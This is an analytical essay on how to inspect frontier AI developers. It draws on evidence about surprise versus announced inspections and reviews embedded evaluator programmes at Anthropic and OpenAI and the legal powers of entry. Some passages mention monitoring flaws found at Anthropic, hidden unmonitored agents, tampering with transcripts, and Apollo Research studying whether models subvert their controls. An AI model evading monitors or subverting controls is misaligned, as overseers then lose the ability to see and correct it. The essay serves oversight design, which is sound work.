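The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make drugs for the American market. Its investigators nearly always arrive unannounced at US factories. They have generally given foreign factories notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks, according to *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Visas and access to the plants make surprise inspections harder to arrange abroad.

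Eban (2019) describes the FDA's trial of unannounced and short-notice inspections in India. Altaf Lal, who ran the agency's office there, had found that companies were arranging investigators' local travel, golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal. Hotel staff passed on the investigators' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared information in a WhatsApp group. In December 2013 the agency agreed to let Lal try inspections with short notice or none. Atul Agrawal, the official who organised them, booked travel through the US embassy because people in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

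The first unannounced inspection was scheduled for a Monday in January 2014 at a plant owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. Agrawal feared a leak and moved it to Sunday. The two investigators went straight to the quality control laboratory, where they found dozens of workers preparing documents for an inspection they expected the next day. Some were backdating forms for staff training, laboratory analysis and cleaning, and a notebook on one desk listed the documents they needed to forge.

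This plant was preparing to pass off forged records in an inspection that was officially a surprise. If the investigators had come on Monday as planned, they might have found complete and plausible paperwork. The warning an organisation actually receives is therefore what matters, and it can be much longer than anyone intended.

At another site in the pilot, investigators found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist. Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding, "Official Action Indicated", rose by almost 60% under the programme. That is a far larger effect than in factories and hospitals, but it is hard to interpret. Eban gives neither the underlying counts nor a comparison group. The pilot changed travel arrangements and secrecy as well as how much notice sites received. It also began only months after Ranbaxy had pleaded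 guilty to seven felonies over falsified data, which may have made investigators more suspicious everywhere. The individual discoveries are better evidence than the percentage, because an announced visit would not have caught the forgers at work on a Sunday.

The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 and later said only that it had decided to do so after an evaluation. It started another in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025), the FDA had carried out 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Having both announced and unannounced inspections could support a proper comparison, although the numbers are small. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports receiving the FDA's April 2023 evaluation of the first phase in India. In January 2025 the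 FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

Four months later the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. The announcement doesn't compare the announced and unannounced visits in the pilot. The agency also promised clearer rules on refusing hotels and transport from the companies under inspection, which would close one of the leaks Lal had found.

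### Which sites get the surprise

According to the same announcement, the FDA found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, although foreign firms had often had weeks to prepare and American firms usually had no warning. The more likely explanation is that the foreign plants the agency visited were worse, not that giving notice led inspectors to find more problems.

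More often, the comparison overstates the effect of surprise, because inspectors save their surprise visits for sites they already suspect. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) explains that the FDA ranks more than 4,000 drug plants by risk for routine inspections, and makes "for-cause" visits after complaints, reports of quality problems or earlier regulatory action.

If 40 of 100 plants with complaints against them have serious violations, compared with 10 of 100 plants without complaints, an agency that surprises the first group and makes appointments with the second will report four times as many serious findings from its surprise visits. This would be true even if inspectors could have found the same things after a month's notice. A raw difference in violations therefore tends to overstate the effect of surprise.

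Researchers can avoid this by drawing lots, as in Denmark, or by comparing a site with itself, as Short and colleagues did. The second method is weaker because a factory may get its surprise visit in a bad month and its announced visit in a good one. Who inspects also matters. Members of Congress found "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in the FDA's foreign programme, Pharma Manufacturing reports. If the toughest investigators made most of the surprise visits, their toughness would look like an effect of surprise. The Danish researchers addressed this by using the same nine inspectors for all the visits, in randomly assigned teams.

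There are too few frontier AI developers to learn much by randomly assigning some companies to surprise visits and others to announced ones. An inspector could instead randomly choose which visits to each developer come with notice. Without something like this, people will credit surprise for discoveries that came from tip-offs. If an inspector arrives unannounced after a leak to the press and finds unmonitored agents, the discovery is mostly due to the leak.

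### Finding more and improving more

Unannounced audits might find more violations without leading to more of them being fixed. To test this, Hugill and colleagues compared each of 8,677 audits at 4,940 factories with an earlier audit of the same factory. The average number of violations fell from 7.2 to 5.6. The estimated fall was 23% when the earlier audit had been announced and 19% when it had not.

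They attribute this to trust. Auditors and brand managers told them that an unannounced audit feels like policing, while an announced one signals cooperation, which a factory may return by fixing problems. Well-trained auditors also seemed to bring about more improvement than less trained ones, but only after announced visits, presumably because managers are more willing to take advice from auditors who gave notice.

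The difference of four percentage points is modest, however, and the researchers did not decide which audits to announce. Buyers who give notice may also be more patient about deadlines or more willing to help with repairs, which could explain the improvement. The estimate became slightly smaller and less certain when the researchers left out pairs of audits that were unusually close together or far apart. "Improvement" here also means fewer recorded violations at the next audit, which a factory that has learned what auditors look for could achieve by hiding violations better.

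Hugill and colleagues point out a possible bias in the opposite direction. If notice allowed factories to hide violations at the first audit, their initial counts would have been artificially low, and later improvement would have been harder to detect. This makes the result somewhat stronger than it looks.

Supporters of surprise inspections argue that an organisation that never knows when inspectors will come has to stay ready all the time, so it should behave better between visits. The evidence for this is thin. Ehlers and colleagues note that studies of American hospitals have given no clear picture of any effect from the Joint Commission's move to unannounced visits. Barnett and colleagues found that deaths fell in the week of a surprise visit, even though the hospitals already expected one at some point, which suggests that they were not always ready.

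Short and Toffel conclude that brands should use unannounced audits to learn what conditions are like, and announced audits by highly trained auditors to change them. An AI developer probably needs both kinds of visit. Surprise would not have helped METR find the disguised-traffic flaw at Anthropic, because the company did not know about it.

### The concealment-time rule

Suppose an organisation knows about a violation, wants to hide it, and starts hiding it as soon as it learns that an inspector is coming. If it can finish before a surprise visitor reaches the evidence, then the surprise visitor and the visitor with an appointment will both miss the violation. If it could not finish even during the notice period, both have the same chance of finding it. Surprise helps only in between:

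warning actually received < concealment time < notice given for an announced visit

A site's actual warning time includes any time it gains from leaks before the visit and delays at the door. The Ranbaxy plant would have had at least a day's warning, even though officially it had none.

A further condition is that the organisation could remove all evidence of the practice during the notice period. If workers still have their payslips, or a bank still has the record of a payment, an inspector can find the violation on an announced visit, even after it has stopped. The time the organisation needs to destroy evidence is part of the concealment time.

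The rule also suggests that the number of findings surprise adds is the number of violations that meet both conditions, multiplied by the chance that the inspector recognises a visible violation. If 4 of a factory's 20 violations meet both conditions and the auditor notices half of what is visible, surprise adds two findings. The average effect in social audits may have been so small because a long checklist includes many items that factories don't bother to hide and some that they hide every day.

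Surprise visits have the greatest advantage over announced ones in finding blocked fire exits. Staff can unlock a chained door in a minute and move a stack of cartons in perhaps an hour, so several weeks' notice gives them plenty of time to do either, and a door opened that morning looks the same as one that is always open. Even on a surprise visit, a short wait at reception can give staff enough time to unlock the door, though probably not to move the cartons.

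An unannounced visit doesn't help if the auditor fails to check the site properly. The audit report on Ali Enterprises, the Pakistani factory that caught fire in 2012, stated that the exits were kept unlocked. *Criticism of social audits* (Klampfl, 2026) recounts that a later investigation found this to be false, along with the report's claims about fire extinguishers and fire drills. Staff may have unlocked the doors just for the day of the audit, or the auditors may never have tried them. An unannounced visit would have helped only in the first case.

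False wage books can fall on either side of the lower limit. A factory that always keeps a second payroll needs almost no time to conceal the fraud, so surprise doesn't help. A factory that would have to forge months of records needs days or weeks, so surprise can work very well. Once an organisation expects surprise visits, it has a reason to keep its forgeries up to date, so the first unannounced inspection is likely to find more than the fifth. Real payslips and bank transfers would expose the fraud in both cases, with or without notice.

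Surprise adds little when the problem is an unsound building, because strengthening the columns would take longer than the notice given for almost any audit. The owner can plaster over a crack in an afternoon, but that will not fool a structural engineer. A social auditor is likely to miss the danger even on a surprise visit, as at Rana Plaza, so the remedy was to change what inspectors examined. Denise Fenton, who ran a certification coalition, said in ASI's *Can You Rely on Factory Audits?* (2020) that most audits have added a structural assessment since the collapse there.

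Semi-announced visits complicate the upper limit, because the organisation has to keep up its pretence for the whole window. A factory can easily keep its exits clear for a month. Doing without overtime for a month in the peak season is much harder, so auditors have a better chance of finding people working late.

At an AI developer, whether a surprise visit finds more than an announced one will often depend on the condition about lasting traces. A gap in monitoring, like a blocked fire exit, lies between the two limits, but the agents' earlier sessions will have left transcripts. If nobody can delete or alter those transcripts without leaving a sign, an inspector could book a visit weeks ahead and still find the gap. Otherwise, surprise is mainly useful for reaching the transcripts before someone tampers with them.

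| Setting | Design | Effect of surprise | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, violations found (Short and colleagues) | 16,795 audits, each factory compared with itself | 0.2 more violations on an average of 6.5; could be chance | Many violations are either not hidden or hidden every day |
| Factories, later improvement (Hugill and colleagues) | 8,677 audits, each compared with the factory's previous one | Violations fell 19% after unannounced audits, 23% after announced ones | Notice may signal trust; buyers who give it may also be more helpful |
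| Danish hospitals (Ehlers and colleagues) | Randomised trial, 23 hospitals | 0.6 percentage points more problems; could be chance | Results had no consequences, so hospitals had little reason to prepare |
| US hospitals (Barnett and colleagues) | Inspection weeks compared with other weeks; all visits unannounced | No comparison with announced visits; fewer deaths in inspection weeks | Staff take more care once inspectors arrive |
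| Indian drug plants, from 2014 (Eban) | Pilot without a reported comparison group | Most serious findings up by almost 60% | Plants needed time to forge records; tougher scrutiny may also have contributed |
| Foreign and domestic drug plants (FDA) | Raw comparison of different plants | Serious deficiencies more than twice as common abroad, despite notice | The plants differed, so the figure does not measure surprise |

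## Who should inspect, who pays them, and whether they should stay on site

An unannounced visit can keep a company from tidying up beforehand, but it doesn't ensure that the inspector is competent or independent. In the factory data, auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and who paid made about three times as much difference as whether the factory knew the date. Frontier developers currently choose their own outside evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see, so anyone designing an inspection has to settle who selects and pays the inspectors and what access they get, as well as the timing.

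### Why some auditors report more than others

Short and colleagues also found that audit teams recorded fewer violations when a member had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or less training in auditing skills, and when all its members were men.

Returning auditors may find less because they look where they looked last time. They may also have become friendly with the managers or, at worst, started taking bribes. Earlier research on government inspectors, which Short and colleagues cite, found that those with a continuing relationship to a site tended to give it the benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties. At an AI developer, an evaluator who tested one set of monitors in the spring might test the same ones in the autumn and overlook a new agent tool that none of them covers.

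In the factory audits, less experienced teams recorded fewer violations. Managers of social auditors told the researchers that experienced auditors can detect child labour even when the children are absent. Inexperience can also raise the count, since new government inspectors often cite every breach because they don't yet trust their judgement about which ones matter. The less experienced audit teams presumably missed more violations than they added by being strict.

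The result for all-male teams may be due to interviews, since many factory workers are women and some will not discuss harassment with a man. A team drawn from a single profession could have a similar weakness at an AI developer. For example, a team of machine-learning researchers may not think to ask the security department who can switch off a log.

These figures count the violations auditors reported, which may differ from the number present. Suppose a factory has ten violations. A new team notices eight and reports them all. A returning team notices the same eight but agrees to overlook two minor ones, so it reports six. In another case, a returning team reports six because the factory has repaired two of the eight since the previous audit. The records show the same drop in both cases, although conditions improved only in the second. To tell whether the auditor was lenient or the factory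 improved, someone has to measure the same thing again soon afterwards.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have a private firm audit their emissions every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the rules for 233 plants picked at random from 473. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements (back-checks). In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks.

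Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so they had been able to measure particulates accurately under the old rules too.

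The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The experiment also concerned a quantity that a second engineer can measure with an instrument. An evaluator's opinion that a developer's monitoring is adequate is harder to check, though a second evaluator can at least re-read the same transcripts.

### Applying the results to AI

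Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord both leave developers to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. AI evaluators are unlikely to be as dishonest as Gujarat's auditors were, since several are non-profits that publish under their own names.

Access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can. An organisation that exists to study frontier models needs developers to let it in, and a developer can decline to invite it back.

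Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue or their spending on computing. An independent body could then use the fund to pay evaluators at a fixed rate. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because there are only a handful of qualified organisations and a developer would soon have met them all. The body could still draw inspectors from several organisations and reshuffle the teams after each visit, which would also limit how many inspectors return to the same developer.

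Back-checks would need fewer people. Suppose an evaluator clears 500 agent sessions, 20 of them wrongly, and a second team re-reads a random tenth. The sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. An evaluator who knows this has good reason to read carefully the first time.

### A small field with many ties

Few people can do this work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Placing six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take 36 people, not counting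 anyone needed for unannounced inspections.

Many of the qualified people also have ties to developers. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees have desks in the shared research centre where it works. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a payment worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

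METR found serious flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March and made them public, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check on Anthropic. The funding trail is indirect, and Gyges admits being unable to prove that anyone meant the money for METR. Gyges is more convincing about METR's lack of authority. However honest METR's staff are, they cannot make Anthropic show them anything it wants to withhold, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

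Excluding everyone with ties to developers would leave very few inspectors who understand the systems, and the factory results suggest that inexperienced teams find less. It seems more practical to have inspectors disclose their ties, keep them away from companies where they recently worked or have close friends, and have someone else check a sample of their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and including cooling-off periods in their contracts, mainly to protect developers' secrets.

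Inspectors can be a security risk too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key gave access only to public models, but an inspector's laptop with access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. In September, Amodei had described such access as ongoing, so the arrangement is closer to residence than to a visit.

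METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

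The effect of these redactions became clear in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Doubts about METR's independence therefore matter more than they would if anyone could check the evidence.

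Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement under which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

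Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models. Short and colleagues cite research in which auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell other services. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic also accepts that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

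### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments differ considerably.

Apollo Research, which studies scheming, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions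 affect what readers can judge.

METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An inspection regime should not count Goodfire's work as an independent check, though it may well make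 OpenAI's models safer.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, starting in early December. The team will have access to a handful of models, with their unedited reasoning, and to many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for further access.

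Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The public will therefore learn nothing directly about the systems that outsiders are least able to test. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to that committee.

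OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for better access while it writes its report, which could make it wary of offending OpenAI. It has promised to disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is a partial safeguard.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit. But if assessors find that the company broke a promise, a delay mostly helps the company, which can announce the violation and the fix together.

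### Altman's pledge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An inspector would want those messages because staff often discuss a problem informally before they write an incident report, and they may never write one.

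Apollo's contact with staff is also limited. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches its evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report a concern about management.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he thinks Altman's pledge has not been met. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord, without mentioning the stronger pledge.

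Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The access goes deeper than a test over an API, but it is narrower than an employee's, and an inspector needs broad access to find something the company did not mention. A team confined to one training run cannot come across a second one by accident. OpenAI also knows when the six weeks and the four months begin and end, so these amount to long announced inspections.

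### Resident inspectors in other industries

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues also cite American laws on banks, nuclear plants and meat production as precedents for working on site. Resident inspectors in these industries have quite different powers and opportunities.

Government inspectors at a slaughterhouse examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards. The plant cannot lawfully slaughter for sale without them, so refusing an inspector means stopping work. Their constant presence is useful because it lets them examine every carcass. No inspector could watch every agent session at a frontier developer, and none has the power to halt the developer's work.

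The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Its regulations require plants to give inspectors the same immediate access that employees have. Plant staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A resident inspector can therefore walk into a control room at three in the morning and surprise the people there, even though everyone knows the plant has one.

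Resident inspectors still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years while the plant had resident inspectors, but neither they nor the operator had properly followed up the signs of corrosion.

Bank examiners are the closest parallel to evaluators at an AI company because they work mostly from records and reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost about $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left information about the traders' portfolio out of its reports to the regulator, and that the regulator had been slow to follow up when reports went missing. Examiners could be in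 the bank's New York offices every day and still miss what was happening in a part of the business they weren't examining.

Banks and nuclear operators pay much of the cost of their own supervision, but they pay a government agency, which sets the fees and assigns the inspectors. This resembles the central payment in Gujarat. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these inspectors also have an employer that the company cannot dismiss.

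### Residents, surprise visitors, or both

The best argument for keeping inspectors on site is that AI developers' systems are hard to understand from outside. During METR's March pilot at Anthropic, one person spent three weeks attacking only part of the monitoring. An inspector visiting for two days would have spent much of that time learning where the logs were. METR and Redwood Research faced other limits during their six days at OpenAI, where they could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

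Resident inspectors can also see problems that come and go between visits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, because it lets evaluators follow changes and check that fixes still work. Where this is not yet feasible, they propose periodic reviews of flexible length, with further visits after serious incidents or major changes. They list unannounced visits as one option for timing, but do not treat them as a substitute for continuous assessment.

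A company would also have to keep up any concealment for as long as an inspector stayed on site. A factory can send underage workers home for one afternoon, but could hardly do so every day for a year. A developer hiding unmonitored agents from a resident inspector would have to keep them out of every system the inspector can search. This would be difficult if the inspector had broad access, and dozens of employees might have to cooperate. But an inspector with access to only one training run and a few approved staff might never come across the agents.

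The main argument for visiting inspectors is that resident inspectors get used to the place. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff for a review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and one supervisor told him that capture had set in within three weeks of arriving at a bank. Residents eat lunch with the people they inspect and need their help every day. They may come to accept the company's explanation for why a certain group of agents runs without monitoring, especially after hearing it many times, whereas a newcomer is more likely to find it odd.

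Resident inspectors can do the continuous work while a separate team checks it without warning. The second team should have a different employer from the residents and be paid from a central fund. Someone outside the company should draw the visit dates by lot and keep them from both the company and the residents. As with the FDA's office in India, a leak could come from the inspectors' own side, and a resident could reveal a visit just by cancelling a meeting.

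The visitors would repeat a random sample of the residents' checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and the residents' knowledge would save them a lot of time on this. They would also choose some systems to examine without asking the residents for advice, because if they relied entirely on the residents' account of the company, they would miss anything it left out.

Comparing two independent teams' findings also gives an estimate of how many problems both missed. If the residents found 12 problems and the visitors found 8, including 6 of the same ones, then the visitors found half of the problems the residents found. Assuming the visitors also found about half of all the problems, there are 12 × 8 / 6 = 16 in total. The teams found 14 different problems, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because some problems are hard for anyone to find and others are in systems that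 neither team can enter.

This arrangement needs even more evaluators than residence alone. Those resident at one developer could make surprise visits to another, which would make use of scarce skills and let them compare practices. Developers would object that these evaluators might carry secrets between competitors, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluators might also go easy on each other's work if they expected to swap roles soon. Drawing the visitors from several organisations would reduce that risk, but until the field grows, probably no one could staff more than a small team making a few unannounced checks a year.

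## Getting in without warning and securing the records

An AI developer can turn away unannounced inspectors who have no legal right to enter. Officials in the European Union and South Korea now have that right, although legislators wrote it mostly with products in mind. American inspectors would need a new law or the developer's consent. Once inside, inspectors have to reach the records before anyone changes them, which depends more on preparations made months earlier than on legal powers.

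### Powers of entry in the European Union

The EU's market surveillance regulation (2019/1020) applies to products from toys to machinery, and the AI Act extends it to AI systems. Under Article 14, every member state must let its authorities carry out unannounced on-site inspections and enter any premises a company uses for its business. Member states may also require a court to approve each use of these powers (EUR-Lex, 2024). The inspection can still be unannounced if the judge decides without hearing the company.

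The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, now holds most of this power over frontier developers. A July 2026 amendment, also published by EUR-Lex, gives the office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If the company resists, national authorities must help and can call the police. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €5 million a day for a company with annual sales of €36.5 billion. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

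The office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, so a surprise inspection would have to happen before then, which is allowed. The office must also tell the national authority before each inspection, so more people could leak the date.

Article 60 of the AI Act covers the real-world tests that companies run on high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, before selling them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* shows that national authorities can inspect these tests unannounced, on site or remotely. This power would rarely apply to the coding agents in a developer's research department.

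The Act's rules on catastrophic risk apply mainly to general-purpose models, for which the Commission has no right of entry. It can demand documents under Article 91 and access to a model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to give reasons and set a deadline, so the developer always has notice. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

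The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators' access to include a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything an employee can open. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. An evaluation announced in advance could therefore still surprise the developer, because its staff would not know what the evaluators were examining.

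It is unclear how far any of these powers reach into a developer's internal work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls the question open and gives arguments on both sides. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use in the EU. But it excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is released or put into service (text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory). An unreleased agent that writes code for the next model is arguably both a tool in daily use and part of the research. A developer could go to court over whether the Act covers such an agent while the inspectors waited.

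The AI Office could inspect a developer's premises over a suspicion about a product and happen to find a problem in the developer's research, but it could not safely use the product as a pretext to look for one. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled two Commission inspections of the rail company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before an earlier inspection.

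Location is another difficulty, because the right of entry covers only premises in the EU and most frontier developers have their main offices in the United States. Inspectors in Dublin would want to open records stored in California. Similarly, after raiding the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in 2024, the Commission demanded emails stored in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, but the court's president refused. The ruling was only interim, but it suggests that storing records abroad does not put them out of reach.

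### The United States and South Korea

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An inspector could check a developer's records against these deadlines. For example, if staff had discussed a critical incident three weeks earlier and the developer still hadn't reported it, that would be a violation. But SB 53 gives officials no right to enter and look for violations. The auditors required by Illinois's SB 315 get their access from a contract with the developer.

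*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while empowering governments to verify their claims. Without a right of entry, the state has to do much of that verification with documents the companies wrote.

A state could pass a law on surprise inspections, but the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, would limit it. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the non-public parts of a business without consent. To get one, they don't need evidence that the business broke the law. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the court accepted that a warrant could rest on a neutral plan for choosing which sites to inspect. Drawing visit dates by lot would fit this rule well, and a judge can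 issue the warrant without telling the company.

Inspectors can inspect businesses without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, including liquor, firearms and mining. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, even though they need licences and must follow many rules. Frontier developers face fewer industry-specific rules, so they would probably not qualify either.

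*Patel* also held that a business must have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before it is penalised for refusing. This could delay inspectors by days. But the court added that officers who reasonably suspect tampering may guard the records in the meantime. At an AI developer, inspectors could do this by copying the records and keeping the copy sealed until a judge decides.

Consent would avoid the need for a warrant. A developer could agree by contract to admit inspectors at any time, although Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to accept unannounced visits.

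South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science ministry send officials into a company's offices to inspect its records if it suspects a breach of the duties on labelling, safety or high-impact AI. Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, but makes an exception where notice would let the company destroy evidence. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

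| Law | Right of entry | Notice | Reach into internal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance regulation and AI Act, Article 75a | Yes, for premises in the EU | None required | Products; internal use is disputed |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Yes, for real-world tests | None required | Only tests of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | No | A stated period | Deep access to the model; internal-only models are disputed |
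| California SB 53 | No | Does not apply | Reports on risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | None for officials; yearly audit under contract | As the contract provides | Compliance with the law's safety duties |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Yes | Seven days, unless evidence is at risk | Records relevant to a suspected breach |

### Raids on digital evidence

European competition officials have long searched offices for digital evidence. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in a draft AI Act amendment to theirs. In a competition raid, Commission inspectors often arrive at several companies or sites at once so that one cannot warn another. They ask the company's IT staff to block certain accounts, then search servers, laptops and phones with forensic software. If they run out of time, they can take a sealed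 copy of the data to Brussels and finish the search there with the company's lawyers present.

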